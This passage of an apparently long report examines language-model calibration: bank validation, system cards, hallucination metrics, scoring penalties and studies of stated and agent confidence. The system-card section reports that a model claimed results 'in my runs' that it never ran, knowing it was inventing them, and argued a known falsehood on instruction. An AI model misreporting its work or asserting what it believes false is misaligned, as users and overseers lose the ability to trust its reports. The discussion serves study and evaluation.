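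Monitoring is difficult because the developer decides when the model changes, and may retire a version a few months after a bank validates it. A new instruction from the bank's own software team could also undo a validation, even if the developer changed nothing. Terranova and colleagues found that simply prompting models to hedge can worsen their calibration.

Outcomes analysis is more promising, because someone can look up the correct debt payments in the accounts. It takes labor, however, and many tasks have no single correct answer. Agus Sudjianto, who used to run model risk management at Wells Fargo, and his colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024. It is meant for systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents, such as a bank's lending policies:

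1. Software sorts the documents by topic and generates test questions from each topic, so that rare subjects get tested too.
2. Automated measures score the answers, for example on how closely they match the source documents.
3. People mark a sample of the same answers. The validator uses their verdicts to convert the automated scores into probabilities that a person would accept the answer, and identifies the cases where the automated score is too uncertain to rely on.
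4. The validator rewords questions, adds misleading ones and asks about subjects the documents don't cover.
5. The validator breaks the failures down by topic and type of question to find weak spots.

The third step calibrates the marking instead of the model. Without it, a bank that uses one language model to grade another would not know how accurate the grader is. The method lets a bank validate a model without the developer's help. But people still have to mark answers, and a sample large enough to judge the system overall may be far too small to judge it on each topic.

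### What the developer's calibration data would add

The bank in the example wants to accept every answer with a stated confidence of 95% and have staff check the rest. If 5,000 answers a month have that confidence and the model is calibrated, about 250 of them will be wrong. If the true accuracy is 85%, as in the first worked example, about 750 will be wrong.

If a model is only 85% accurate on answers it gives with 95% confidence, a validator who marks 200 of them can easily detect the problem. A calibrated model would get ten wrong on average, and 16 or more wrong only 4% of the time. A model with 85% accuracy would almost always get more than 16 wrong. Suppose instead that the model is accurate enough on nine of ten types of document but only 85% accurate on the tenth, perhaps scanned accounts with complicated tables. If the validator divides the 200 checks evenly, each type gets 20,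 and the validator needs at least four errors to reject 95% accuracy at the 5% level. The model would make four or more errors on the weak type only 35% of the time.

The developer can run far more tests. With 2,000 marked answers for each type of document, it could estimate the model's accuracy when it states 95% confidence to within about two percentage points. If the developer published the results by type, the validator would know which types to check most closely.

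| How the validator uses 200 checks | Checks on the weak type | Errors needed to reject 95% accuracy | Chance of detecting 85% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly across ten types | 20 | 4 | 35% |
| Mostly on the type the developer's results single out | 150 | 13 | 99% |

The bank still has to do its own checks, because the developer tested different documents with different instructions. Banks with few defaults similarly use outside data to compare with their own estimates. If the developer's results point to scanned tables but the bank's real problem is foreign-language accounts, the second plan will probably miss it, because it leaves only 50 checks for the other nine types. A cautious validator would spread more of the checks across the document types.

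The validator needs the model's accuracy at each level of stated confidence, broken down by task, together with the number of answers and the exact wording of the test. A single ECE for the whole model would be of little help. If the developer also disclosed the questions and scoring method, the bank could run the same test on its own system and see whether its instructions had changed the model's calibration. Results for the old and new versions on the same test would also help the bank decide how much to revalidate after an update.

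A bank could try to get all this by contract, and the largest may succeed. Smaller banks have little bargaining power with a handful of frontier developers. Under SR 11-7 they could tell a vendor that their supervisor expected test results, but that argument is harder to make now that the guidance excludes generative AI. They remain responsible for the outcome. The commentator McKenzie argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (2026) that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and can't see into. In September 2026 the federal agencies proposed new guidance on banks' relationships with outside suppliers. A bank would stay liable for what its suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal is non-binding,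 and the agencies are accepting comments until December 16, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports.

Bank supervisors can therefore make banks ask developers for calibration data, but developers don't have to provide it. Requiring developers to disclose it would close that gap, and would also inform hospitals, law firms and other deployers that have no supervisor asking about their models.

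## What AI developers publish about their models' confidence

Developers' published reports contain little calibration data. OpenAI included some in its 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The company tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions at two stages of development and compared the probability the model gave each option with how often options given that probability were correct. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant, the error was 0.074, about ten times as high.

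GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test used token probabilities, which most users never see. But later research has found the same pattern in other models, and the first half of the pattern has a fairly good explanation.

### Why pretraining produces calibrated probabilities

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the good calibration to the quantity that pretraining minimizes. This is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerated probabilities make it worse. Suppose a model gives 80% to continuations that turn out to be right 60% of the time:

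```
loss at 80% = −0.6 × ln(0.8) − 0.4 × ln(0.2) = 0.78
loss at 60% = −0.6 × ln(0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4) = 0.67
```

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss, so training pushes the model that way. Kalai and colleagues generalize this argument. They imagine multiplying every probability above some threshold by the same factor and rescaling the rest so that the total is still 1. The rate at which the loss changes equals the model's miscalibration at that threshold. If the miscalibration isn't zero, training can still lower the loss with a small adjustment of this kind. They note that calibration at one threshold is a weaker property than a low ECE.

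A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can only spread its probability over many dates. If it has to give a date, it will probably give a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but whether it does depends largely on post-training.

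### What post-training does to confidence

In post-training, the developer rewards the model for responses that people prefer or that pass tests. This process doesn't have to penalize exaggerated confidence, and parts of it may encourage it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that the automated judges used in post-training often favor confident responses whether or not they are correct. It also cites research suggesting that training on human preferences can concentrate probability on one answer, leaving less for others that might be right.

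Their own study, from June 2026, separates two possible causes that earlier work had mixed together. Post-trained models normally run in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Perhaps the format was to blame and not the training. The researchers took six openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ran each one three ways on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. These are the averages across the six models:

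| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, no chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training accounts for most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format adds a little. Accuracy rose at each step, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that calibration was getting worse. The study scores the probability of all four options, as OpenAI did, so its ECEs aren't comparable with ECEs based only on the answers a model chose.

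Individual models varied widely around these averages. The ECE of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while that of the smallest Gemma model rose from 0.062 to 0.421. In all three families, the larger model lost less calibration than the smaller one. Frontier models probably lose calibration too, since GPT-4 did, but the size of the loss may differ.

Asking the models for their confidence didn't help. The researchers showed them each of the four options separately and asked how likely it was to be correct. When the models answered with a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the pretrained versions and 0.61 for the post-trained versions in chat format. A model that answered 100% for every option would have scored 0.75, because one option in four is correct. So the post-trained models came fairly close to giving every option full confidence.

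The study's researchers then presented the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The confidence percentages the models stated were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference was 27 points when the models instead chose from a scale of words running from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points in the largest Llama to 35 in the larger Qwen, with no regular relationship to model size.

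Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that pasting the model's answer into a user message and asking about it there improved calibration without retraining. Because of the bias, a published figure is hard to interpret unless readers know the exact layout of the conversation. Two developers with identical models could report quite different ECEs, and the lower one would come from a setup that few users have.

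### Nine reports without a calibration figure

Publishing calibration results did not become common practice after OpenAI's 2023 charts. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed recent public reports for nine model families and found no calibration results in any of them, although the developers reported results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.

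Developers could measure calibration on most of those benchmarks at little extra cost, so expense is a weak excuse for omitting it. Most consist of multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code, and developers already grade each answer. They would only need to record the model's confidence as well, either from the token probabilities or by asking the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare this to adding a column to a table, and attribute its absence to convention. They acknowledge that open-ended writing is harder, because there is no agreed definition of a correct answer or of the model's confidence in it. Developers may also withhold calibration results out of self-interest, since they compete on accuracy and a company that was alone in publishing a poor ECE would look worse than rivals that published none.

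The review describes itself as an illustration and says it may have missed isolated cases. It covers only one report per model family and excludes newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

The word "calibrated" appears in the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. This is useful to scientists, but it is a judgment about how well the model assesses originality, and nobody compared stated probabilities with outcomes. A reader searching system cards for "calibrated" could easily mistake it for such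 a comparison.

### What Anthropic reports about Claude Mythos 5.1

The published results closest to calibration usually concern abstention. For example, the honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes four tests, none of which compares confidence with accuracy. One uses the public questions from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with factual questions on 41 topics. The model must answer from memory, and a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention.

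Mythos 5.1 received a net score of 0.57, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, with abstentions counting as zero. This was slightly below the earlier Mythos 5's score, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

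Because the score hardly changed, the additional correct and incorrect answers must have roughly canceled out. If the two models had the same factual knowledge, this would mean that Mythos 5.1 was answering questions that Mythos 5 declined and getting about half of them right. This is only a rough reading, since their knowledge may well differ. An accuracy figure alone would have made the change look like pure progress.

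The net score by itself says much less. All three of these hypothetical models would score 0.57:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy when it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious model | 57% | 0% | 43% | 100% |
| Middling model | 70% | 13% | 17% | 84% |
| Bold model | 78% | 21% | 1% | 79% |

Anthropic publishes the breakdown for its models as a bar chart, which is more useful to deployers than the score because deployers have different needs. A law firm that can't check citations should want the cautious model, while a quiz team might prefer the bold one.

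Even the full breakdown doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't include how confident the models were in their answers. The middling model is right on 84% of the questions it answers. Its row in the table would be the same whether it expressed about 85% confidence in each answer, which would make it well calibrated, or certainty, which would make it badly overconfident. An abstention shows only that the model's confidence fell below its threshold for answering, which nobody has stated.

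Other findings in the card give reason not to take stated confidence at face value. The MASK test establishes what a model believes, then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure from a user or from the deployer's instructions. Mythos 5.1 did worse than every Claude model since Mythos Preview. When instructed to, it would argue that the moon landing was faked, even though it recognized in its written reasoning that this was false. Calibration results from a developer's own test may therefore not hold under a deployer's instructions.

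Anthropic also describes a coding session in which an early version of the model claimed that one of two game strategies had won decisively "in my runs", although it had not run anything. Output from a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English indicated that the model was aware of inventing the result. If that is correct, asking for a probability might also have produced an invented number. This single example comes from an analysis of transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it doesn't show how often the model invents results.

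### The "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

```
hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + abstained)
```

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Opus and Astra ran at maximum effort, which allows the most reasoning before answering, while Carbon ran at high effort.

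The name suggests the share of all answers that are false, which is a different quantity. A model with a higher hallucination rate can make fewer errors if it also knows more. Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Model B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Model A has more than twice the hallucination rate but makes four fewer errors, because there were only ten questions it didn't answer correctly. The number of errors is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so a buyer needs both figures.

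Higher accuracy can't make up for every high rate, however. Argon, with a rate of 4%, would make at most four errors in 100 questions even if it knew none of the answers. Astra, with a rate of 59%, would have to answer more than 93% of the questions correctly to make as few. Astra would therefore almost certainly give users more false answers than Argon on questions like these, but it might not give more than Opus 5.5, whose rate is 50%.

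The hallucination rate is also a poor guide to calibration. A model that is 90% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated and has no good reason to abstain on any of them. But all ten of its failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100%. A badly overconfident model could lower its rate to zero by refusing every question it found slightly unfamiliar. Some wrong answers also aren't guesses, since a model may repeat a false fact it learned from its training data with no sign of doubt.

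### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models abstain too rarely because most benchmarks discourage it. A correct answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing. With a 10% chance, for example, its expected score is 0.1 points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contained falsehoods.

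"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing when unsure because developers train and select them to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. On these benchmarks, a model that admitted its doubts would score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guessed. Adding a few tests for hallucination wouldn't change this as long as the prominent benchmarks kept rewarding guesses. The paper proposes that the prominent benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers, as some American and Indian entrance exams have done, and state the rule in the question.

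The right deduction follows from a short calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost k points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

```
expected score = p × 1 − (1 − p) × k
```

This is more than zero only if p > k / (1 + k). To make the break-even point equal to a chosen confidence t, set t = k / (1 + k) and solve for k:

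```
t × (1 + k) = k
t = k × (1 − t)
k = t / (1 − t)
```

| Answer only above this confidence (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper mistakenly gives the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. With a threshold of zero, the rule is the same as ordinary scoring.

The model from the worked example in the first section illustrates how the penalty lowers the scores of overconfident models. If the threshold is 75%, each wrong answer loses three points.

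| Stated confidence | Correct | Incorrect | Points if it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 110 | 90 | −160 |
| 80% | 210 | 90 | −60 |
| 95% | 425 | 75 | +200 |

If the model answers everything, it scores −20. If it follows its stated confidence, it skips the 60% group and scores 140. Its 80% answers are right only 70% of the time, so a calibrated version of the same model would skip those as well and score 200. Miscalibration therefore loses the model 60 points at this threshold.

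If a test doesn't state the threshold, the developer has to guess how much it penalizes errors, and a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the threshold also lets an evaluator put the same questions to a model at several thresholds and see whether it abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call doing this well "behavioral calibration". If a model answers some questions at a threshold of 50% but declines them at 75%, between 50% and 75% of those answers should be correct. This would test calibration without asking the model for a number or having to decide what "probably" means.

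Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary scoring, but they don't show experimentally that their proposed change to the scoring would lead developers to produce more honest models. That effect is plausible because companies advertise benchmark results prominently, though they also have customers who complain about invented facts. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who uses it and for what. Their method also treats all errors as equally bad.

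Developers have adopted part of the idea. Anthropic reports a net score for AA-Omniscience that deducts one point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for a threshold of 50%. But AA-Omniscience is a separate test of factual knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues considered adding such tests insufficient. They wanted mainstream benchmarks to change, and the same system card includes results on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that they found gave no credit for "I don't know". A threshold of 50% is also low for many uses. A hospital that wanted answers only above 90% confidence would have to deduct nine points for each error. That would lower the middling model's net score in the earlier table from 0.57 to −0.47 and the bold model's to −1.11, while the cautious model's would stay at 0.57.

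## Measuring the calibration of a general-purpose model

Most of the evidence on the calibration of recent models comes from outside researchers, because developers publish so little about it. These researchers usually test the confidence a model states. The same model can look well calibrated in one study and badly overconfident in another, because the result depends on the questions and how researchers ask them.

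### Two tests of stated confidence

ConfidenceBench has four kinds of questions, with 50 of each. Some require the model to imagine moving objects, such as a marble in a mug that has a hole in the bottom and is then turned upside down. Others require exact arithmetic, and others require recalling a particular word from a famous book. The "unknowable" questions are about facts that a model can't find out, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. They asked each model each question three times, requesting an answer from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct. Five of the 15 models did worse than a random guesser.

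In this selection of their results, the "constant forecast" column shows the Brier score each model would have received if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
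| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but Opus answered fewer questions correctly, so its confidence was more informative. Opus's score was 0.079 better than it would have been with a constant forecast, meaning the same confidence on every question, while Gemini's was 0.040 better. Flash-Lite would have scored far better by giving 55% confidence every time. The human, a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, had the lowest ECE despite answering fewer questions correctly than the leading models.

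On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, but they were correct more often than that, presumably because some of the wrong options were implausible. The way a question is written can therefore cause part of the calibration error, even when the question is meant to have no findable answer.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick out striking results afterwards. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended heavily on how difficult the questions were.

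To isolate that effect, the researchers created LifeEval, a set of questions that each give a person's sex and current age and ask the model to guess the age at death. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers could compare the model's stated confidence with that probability instead of only marking each guess right or wrong. They could also vary the difficulty of the questions while keeping the subject the same.

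When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. So they were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues explain both by saying that confidence changes with difficulty, but less than accuracy does.

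The mix of easy and hard questions can therefore determine whether a model looks overconfident. With the LifeEval averages, a test with 32% hardest and 68% easiest questions would show no overconfidence overall, because overconfidence on the hardest questions would cancel out underconfidence on the easiest, but the ECE would still be about 0.16.

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best ECE, 0.025, but its ECE on ConfidenceBench was 0.198, one of the worst. LifeEval asks hundreds of nearly identical questions about a subject with well-known statistics, and the life tables may have been in the models' training data. A good LifeEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be lower when its arithmetic is wrong.

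The two studies also handled unusable replies differently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so that a model couldn't improve its score by refusing hard questions. Michael and colleagues dropped such replies, including 54 in which a model said something like "maybe", and kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable answer, which left 86 of the 230 logic questions. A published calibration figure should come with the number of questions excluded and the reason.

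### How the researcher asks

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the effect of the method alone. They took the answers and stated confidence that five small open models had given for questions from four datasets, and kept both fixed. They then read the token probabilities of each answer in different contexts, including after the question alone and after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right.

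The same answers had an average token probability of 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. Their ranking also changed, and the AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. Stated confidence therefore appears to separate right from wrong answers better than token probability does after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. The prompt also changed which signal had the better ECE in eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

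By contrast, replacing the usual ten-bin ECE with other estimators of calibration error changed the comparison by less than 0.03, about a tenth of the effect of the context. A rule that specified the bins but not the prompt would leave open the choice that affects the result more. For this reason, Kim and Kang propose a reporting checklist.

Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it, though perhaps less in stronger models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence changed the stated numbers more than rewording the request for an answer. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two phrasings of the request for confidence with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting confidences. This suggests that the phrasing had little effect on which answers the models were more confident in, but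 doesn't show whether it raised or lowered their confidence overall.

Models tend to state their confidence in multiples of 5%, which adds to the problem. On LifeEval, 91% of chat models' stated confidences were such multiples. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) points out that if nearly all the confidences fall on two or three values, most of the bins used to calculate ECE are empty or almost empty, which makes the estimate unreliable.

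The differences between methods can be large. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models score texts for qualities such as politeness and formality. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE was 0.18 when its confidence came from token probabilities, 0.46 when it stated its confidence as a number, and 0.60 when the researchers asked it whether its score was right and used the probability of the token "True".

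### Conversations and long answers

Nearly all calibration tests ask a question and stop after the reply. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a second turn, in which a simulated user tried to persuade the model to change its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 10 to 20 percentage points higher in the second turn than in the first, depending on the dataset. The model abandoned many more correct answers than incorrect ones, often with increased confidence. In 24% of the conversations in which its confidence rose, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

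These results are for token probabilities. On general-knowledge questions, the ECE of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42. The effect was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, whose token-probability ECE rose by four to six points. The study shows that a calibration figure measured on single questions can become inaccurate after one more message. But all the models were small and the user's messages were deliberately misleading, so it doesn't show what happens when an ordinary user asks a frontier model "are you sure?"

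Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training a small additional network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. For Llama, this reduced the second-turn ECE to between 0.02 and 0.06. Developers of closed models could do the same, but outsiders couldn't because they can't access that activity.

Long answers raise a different difficulty, because a page can contain thirty true statements and three false ones. Researchers usually divide such an answer into separate factual claims, obtain a confidence for each, and check each against sources. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does this on four sets of questions that call for long factual answers, such as biographies, and calculates the ECE, Brier score and AUROC over the claims. It gives the most weight to the AUROC, because a constant forecast can do well on ECE and can even have a better Brier score than an informative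 but overconfident model. However, the AUROC doesn't measure whether the stated confidence matches the claims' accuracy.

The checking usually involves another language model, which also makes mistakes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used GPT-5 to judge the individual claims in solutions to hard mathematics problems. Frontier models had better calibration scores than the smaller models the researchers trained, but only because more of their claims were correct. The frontier models' accuracy was almost the same whether they stated high or low confidence.

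It is also unclear how to combine confidence in individual claims into confidence in the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the claims are either all true or all false, because the only possible mistake is confusing two people with the same name, the chance is 95%. Claim-level calibration can't distinguish these cases. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims as an open problem.

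### Agents that predict their own success

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading code, editing files and running programs, but its user mostly wants to know whether the finished work is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding programming problems. They then showed each solution to another copy of the same model and asked for the probability that the solution worked.

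| | Tasks solved | Average predicted success | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

With 100 tasks, the success rates are uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, which is far less than the gaps. The AUROCs are close to 0.5, so the models' confidence estimates barely distinguished working solutions from broken ones. Estimates made before starting had slightly higher AUROCs, despite being based on less information, but the differences were not statistically significant.

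Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the task to 37% at halfway and 17% at three-quarters. It must therefore have passed the true success rate of 27% between the last two points. An evaluator who asked at that moment could report that Claude was neither overconfident nor underconfident on average. But its estimates were nearly as low on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, and the AUROC was only 0.52 at both halfway and three-quarters.

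Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions almost equally. A standard statistical correction, fitted to known outcomes, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 but did not make it any better at recognizing failures. A developer could therefore report an excellent ECE in a system card even though the estimates would be of almost no use to an engineer deciding which solutions to review.

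Other recent work also finds overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that confidence exceeded the success rate under all three methods tested, though the confidence scores were useful for ranking. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their own scores on long, specialized tasks, and their predictions were too high on average. Giving them more information about the test procedure reduced the error. The paper also found that repeated runs of the same setup often differed in whether the agent finished at all, and that a reliable comparison takes about five runs per task for each setup, or about 500 runs per setup on a 100-task test.

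Models released since these studies can complete many more programming tasks. This could narrow the gap between confidence and success even if the models were no better at recognizing their failures.

Confidence in a single step is harder to define. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a long task usually has many valid routes, so there may be no fact about whether one action was correct. It instead has the agent state, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed. This is measurable, but a supervisor would want a different number before approving one risky step, such as deleting a database.

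### Subjects, languages and new versions

A single overall figure also hides differences between subjects. Michael and colleagues found that most models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension but overconfident on logic puzzles. The best evidence on how much these differences vary between versions of one model comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from the market Polymarket, about half of which were settled after June 2025. The models received only the question and couldn't look anything up.

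These are Brier scores for the later questions, with the same two models' ConfidenceBench scores in the last row.

| | Questions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| All market questions | about 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.192 |
| ConfidenceBench | 200 | 0.191 | 0.103 |

Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.1 on ConfidenceBench and slightly but significantly worse on the market questions. Its training data ran about five months later, which should have helped it if anything. A developer that applied Opus 4.1's results to Opus 4.6 would have underestimated the newer model's calibration on ConfidenceBench and overestimated it on the market questions. The developer could not have inferred either change from accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

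Some of the variation between subjects arises because events in some categories are harder to predict, which raises even a well-calibrated forecaster's Brier score. The 34 questions on geopolitics are also too few to support a firm conclusion. A report that broke results down by subject would need to give the miscalibration component of the score separately and use enough questions in each subject to estimate it.

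There is much less evidence on languages other than English. ConfidenceBench and the six sets used by Michael and colleagues are entirely in English. Terranova and colleagues found that speakers of different languages read hedges differently, so translating a test could change both the model's confidence and how users interpret it.

### How much a thousand questions reveal

Test questions often come in groups. Twenty may concern the same court case, medical guideline or passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the source will get many of them wrong together. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions in 50 clusters of 20, and the correlation between the results for two questions in the same cluster is 0.2. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent questions is:

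```
equivalent number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
                  = 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)
                  = 208
```

Here n is the number of questions, m the number in each cluster and r the correlation. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy more than doubles.

| Design | Questions | Equivalent number | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
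| 250 clusters of 4 | 1,000 | 625 | ±3.1 points |
| 50 clusters of 20 | 1,000 | 208 | ±5.4 points |
| 50 clusters of 100 | 5,000 | 240 | ±5.1 points |

Writing 4,000 more questions about the same 50 sources adds almost no information, just as more borrowers add little when defaults are correlated. However many questions the tester writes, 50 sources can't provide more information than 250 independent questions at this correlation, so a more precise estimate requires more sources.

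Repeating a question is an extreme case of clustering. ConfidenceBench has 600 responses per model, but only 200 questions. Opus 4.6's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between runs, which reflects only the randomness in its answers. With a different set of 200 questions of the same kinds, its accuracy could easily differ by six points.

ECE also overstates miscalibration in small samples. It counts gaps in both directions as errors, so chance alone pushes it above zero. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 independent questions, which fall into ten groups of 100, and its accuracy in each group is around 80%. Its ECE will be about 0.03, so noise could account for more than half of a regulatory limit of 0.05. The effect is larger with 200 questions, and it probably explains part of the ECE of about 0.07 that the best models had on ConfidenceBench.

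Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of this uncertainty, because a question that happens to be hard affects both. Li and colleagues did this and could detect a difference of 0.009 in the Brier score between the two versions of Opus.

### Forecasting as the nearest thing to a backtest

Testing a model on forecasts of real events has two advantages over other tests. The model can't have learned the answers in training, because no one knows them yet, and its forecasts can later be checked against what happens. In both respects, these forecasts are more like a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts than exam answers are.

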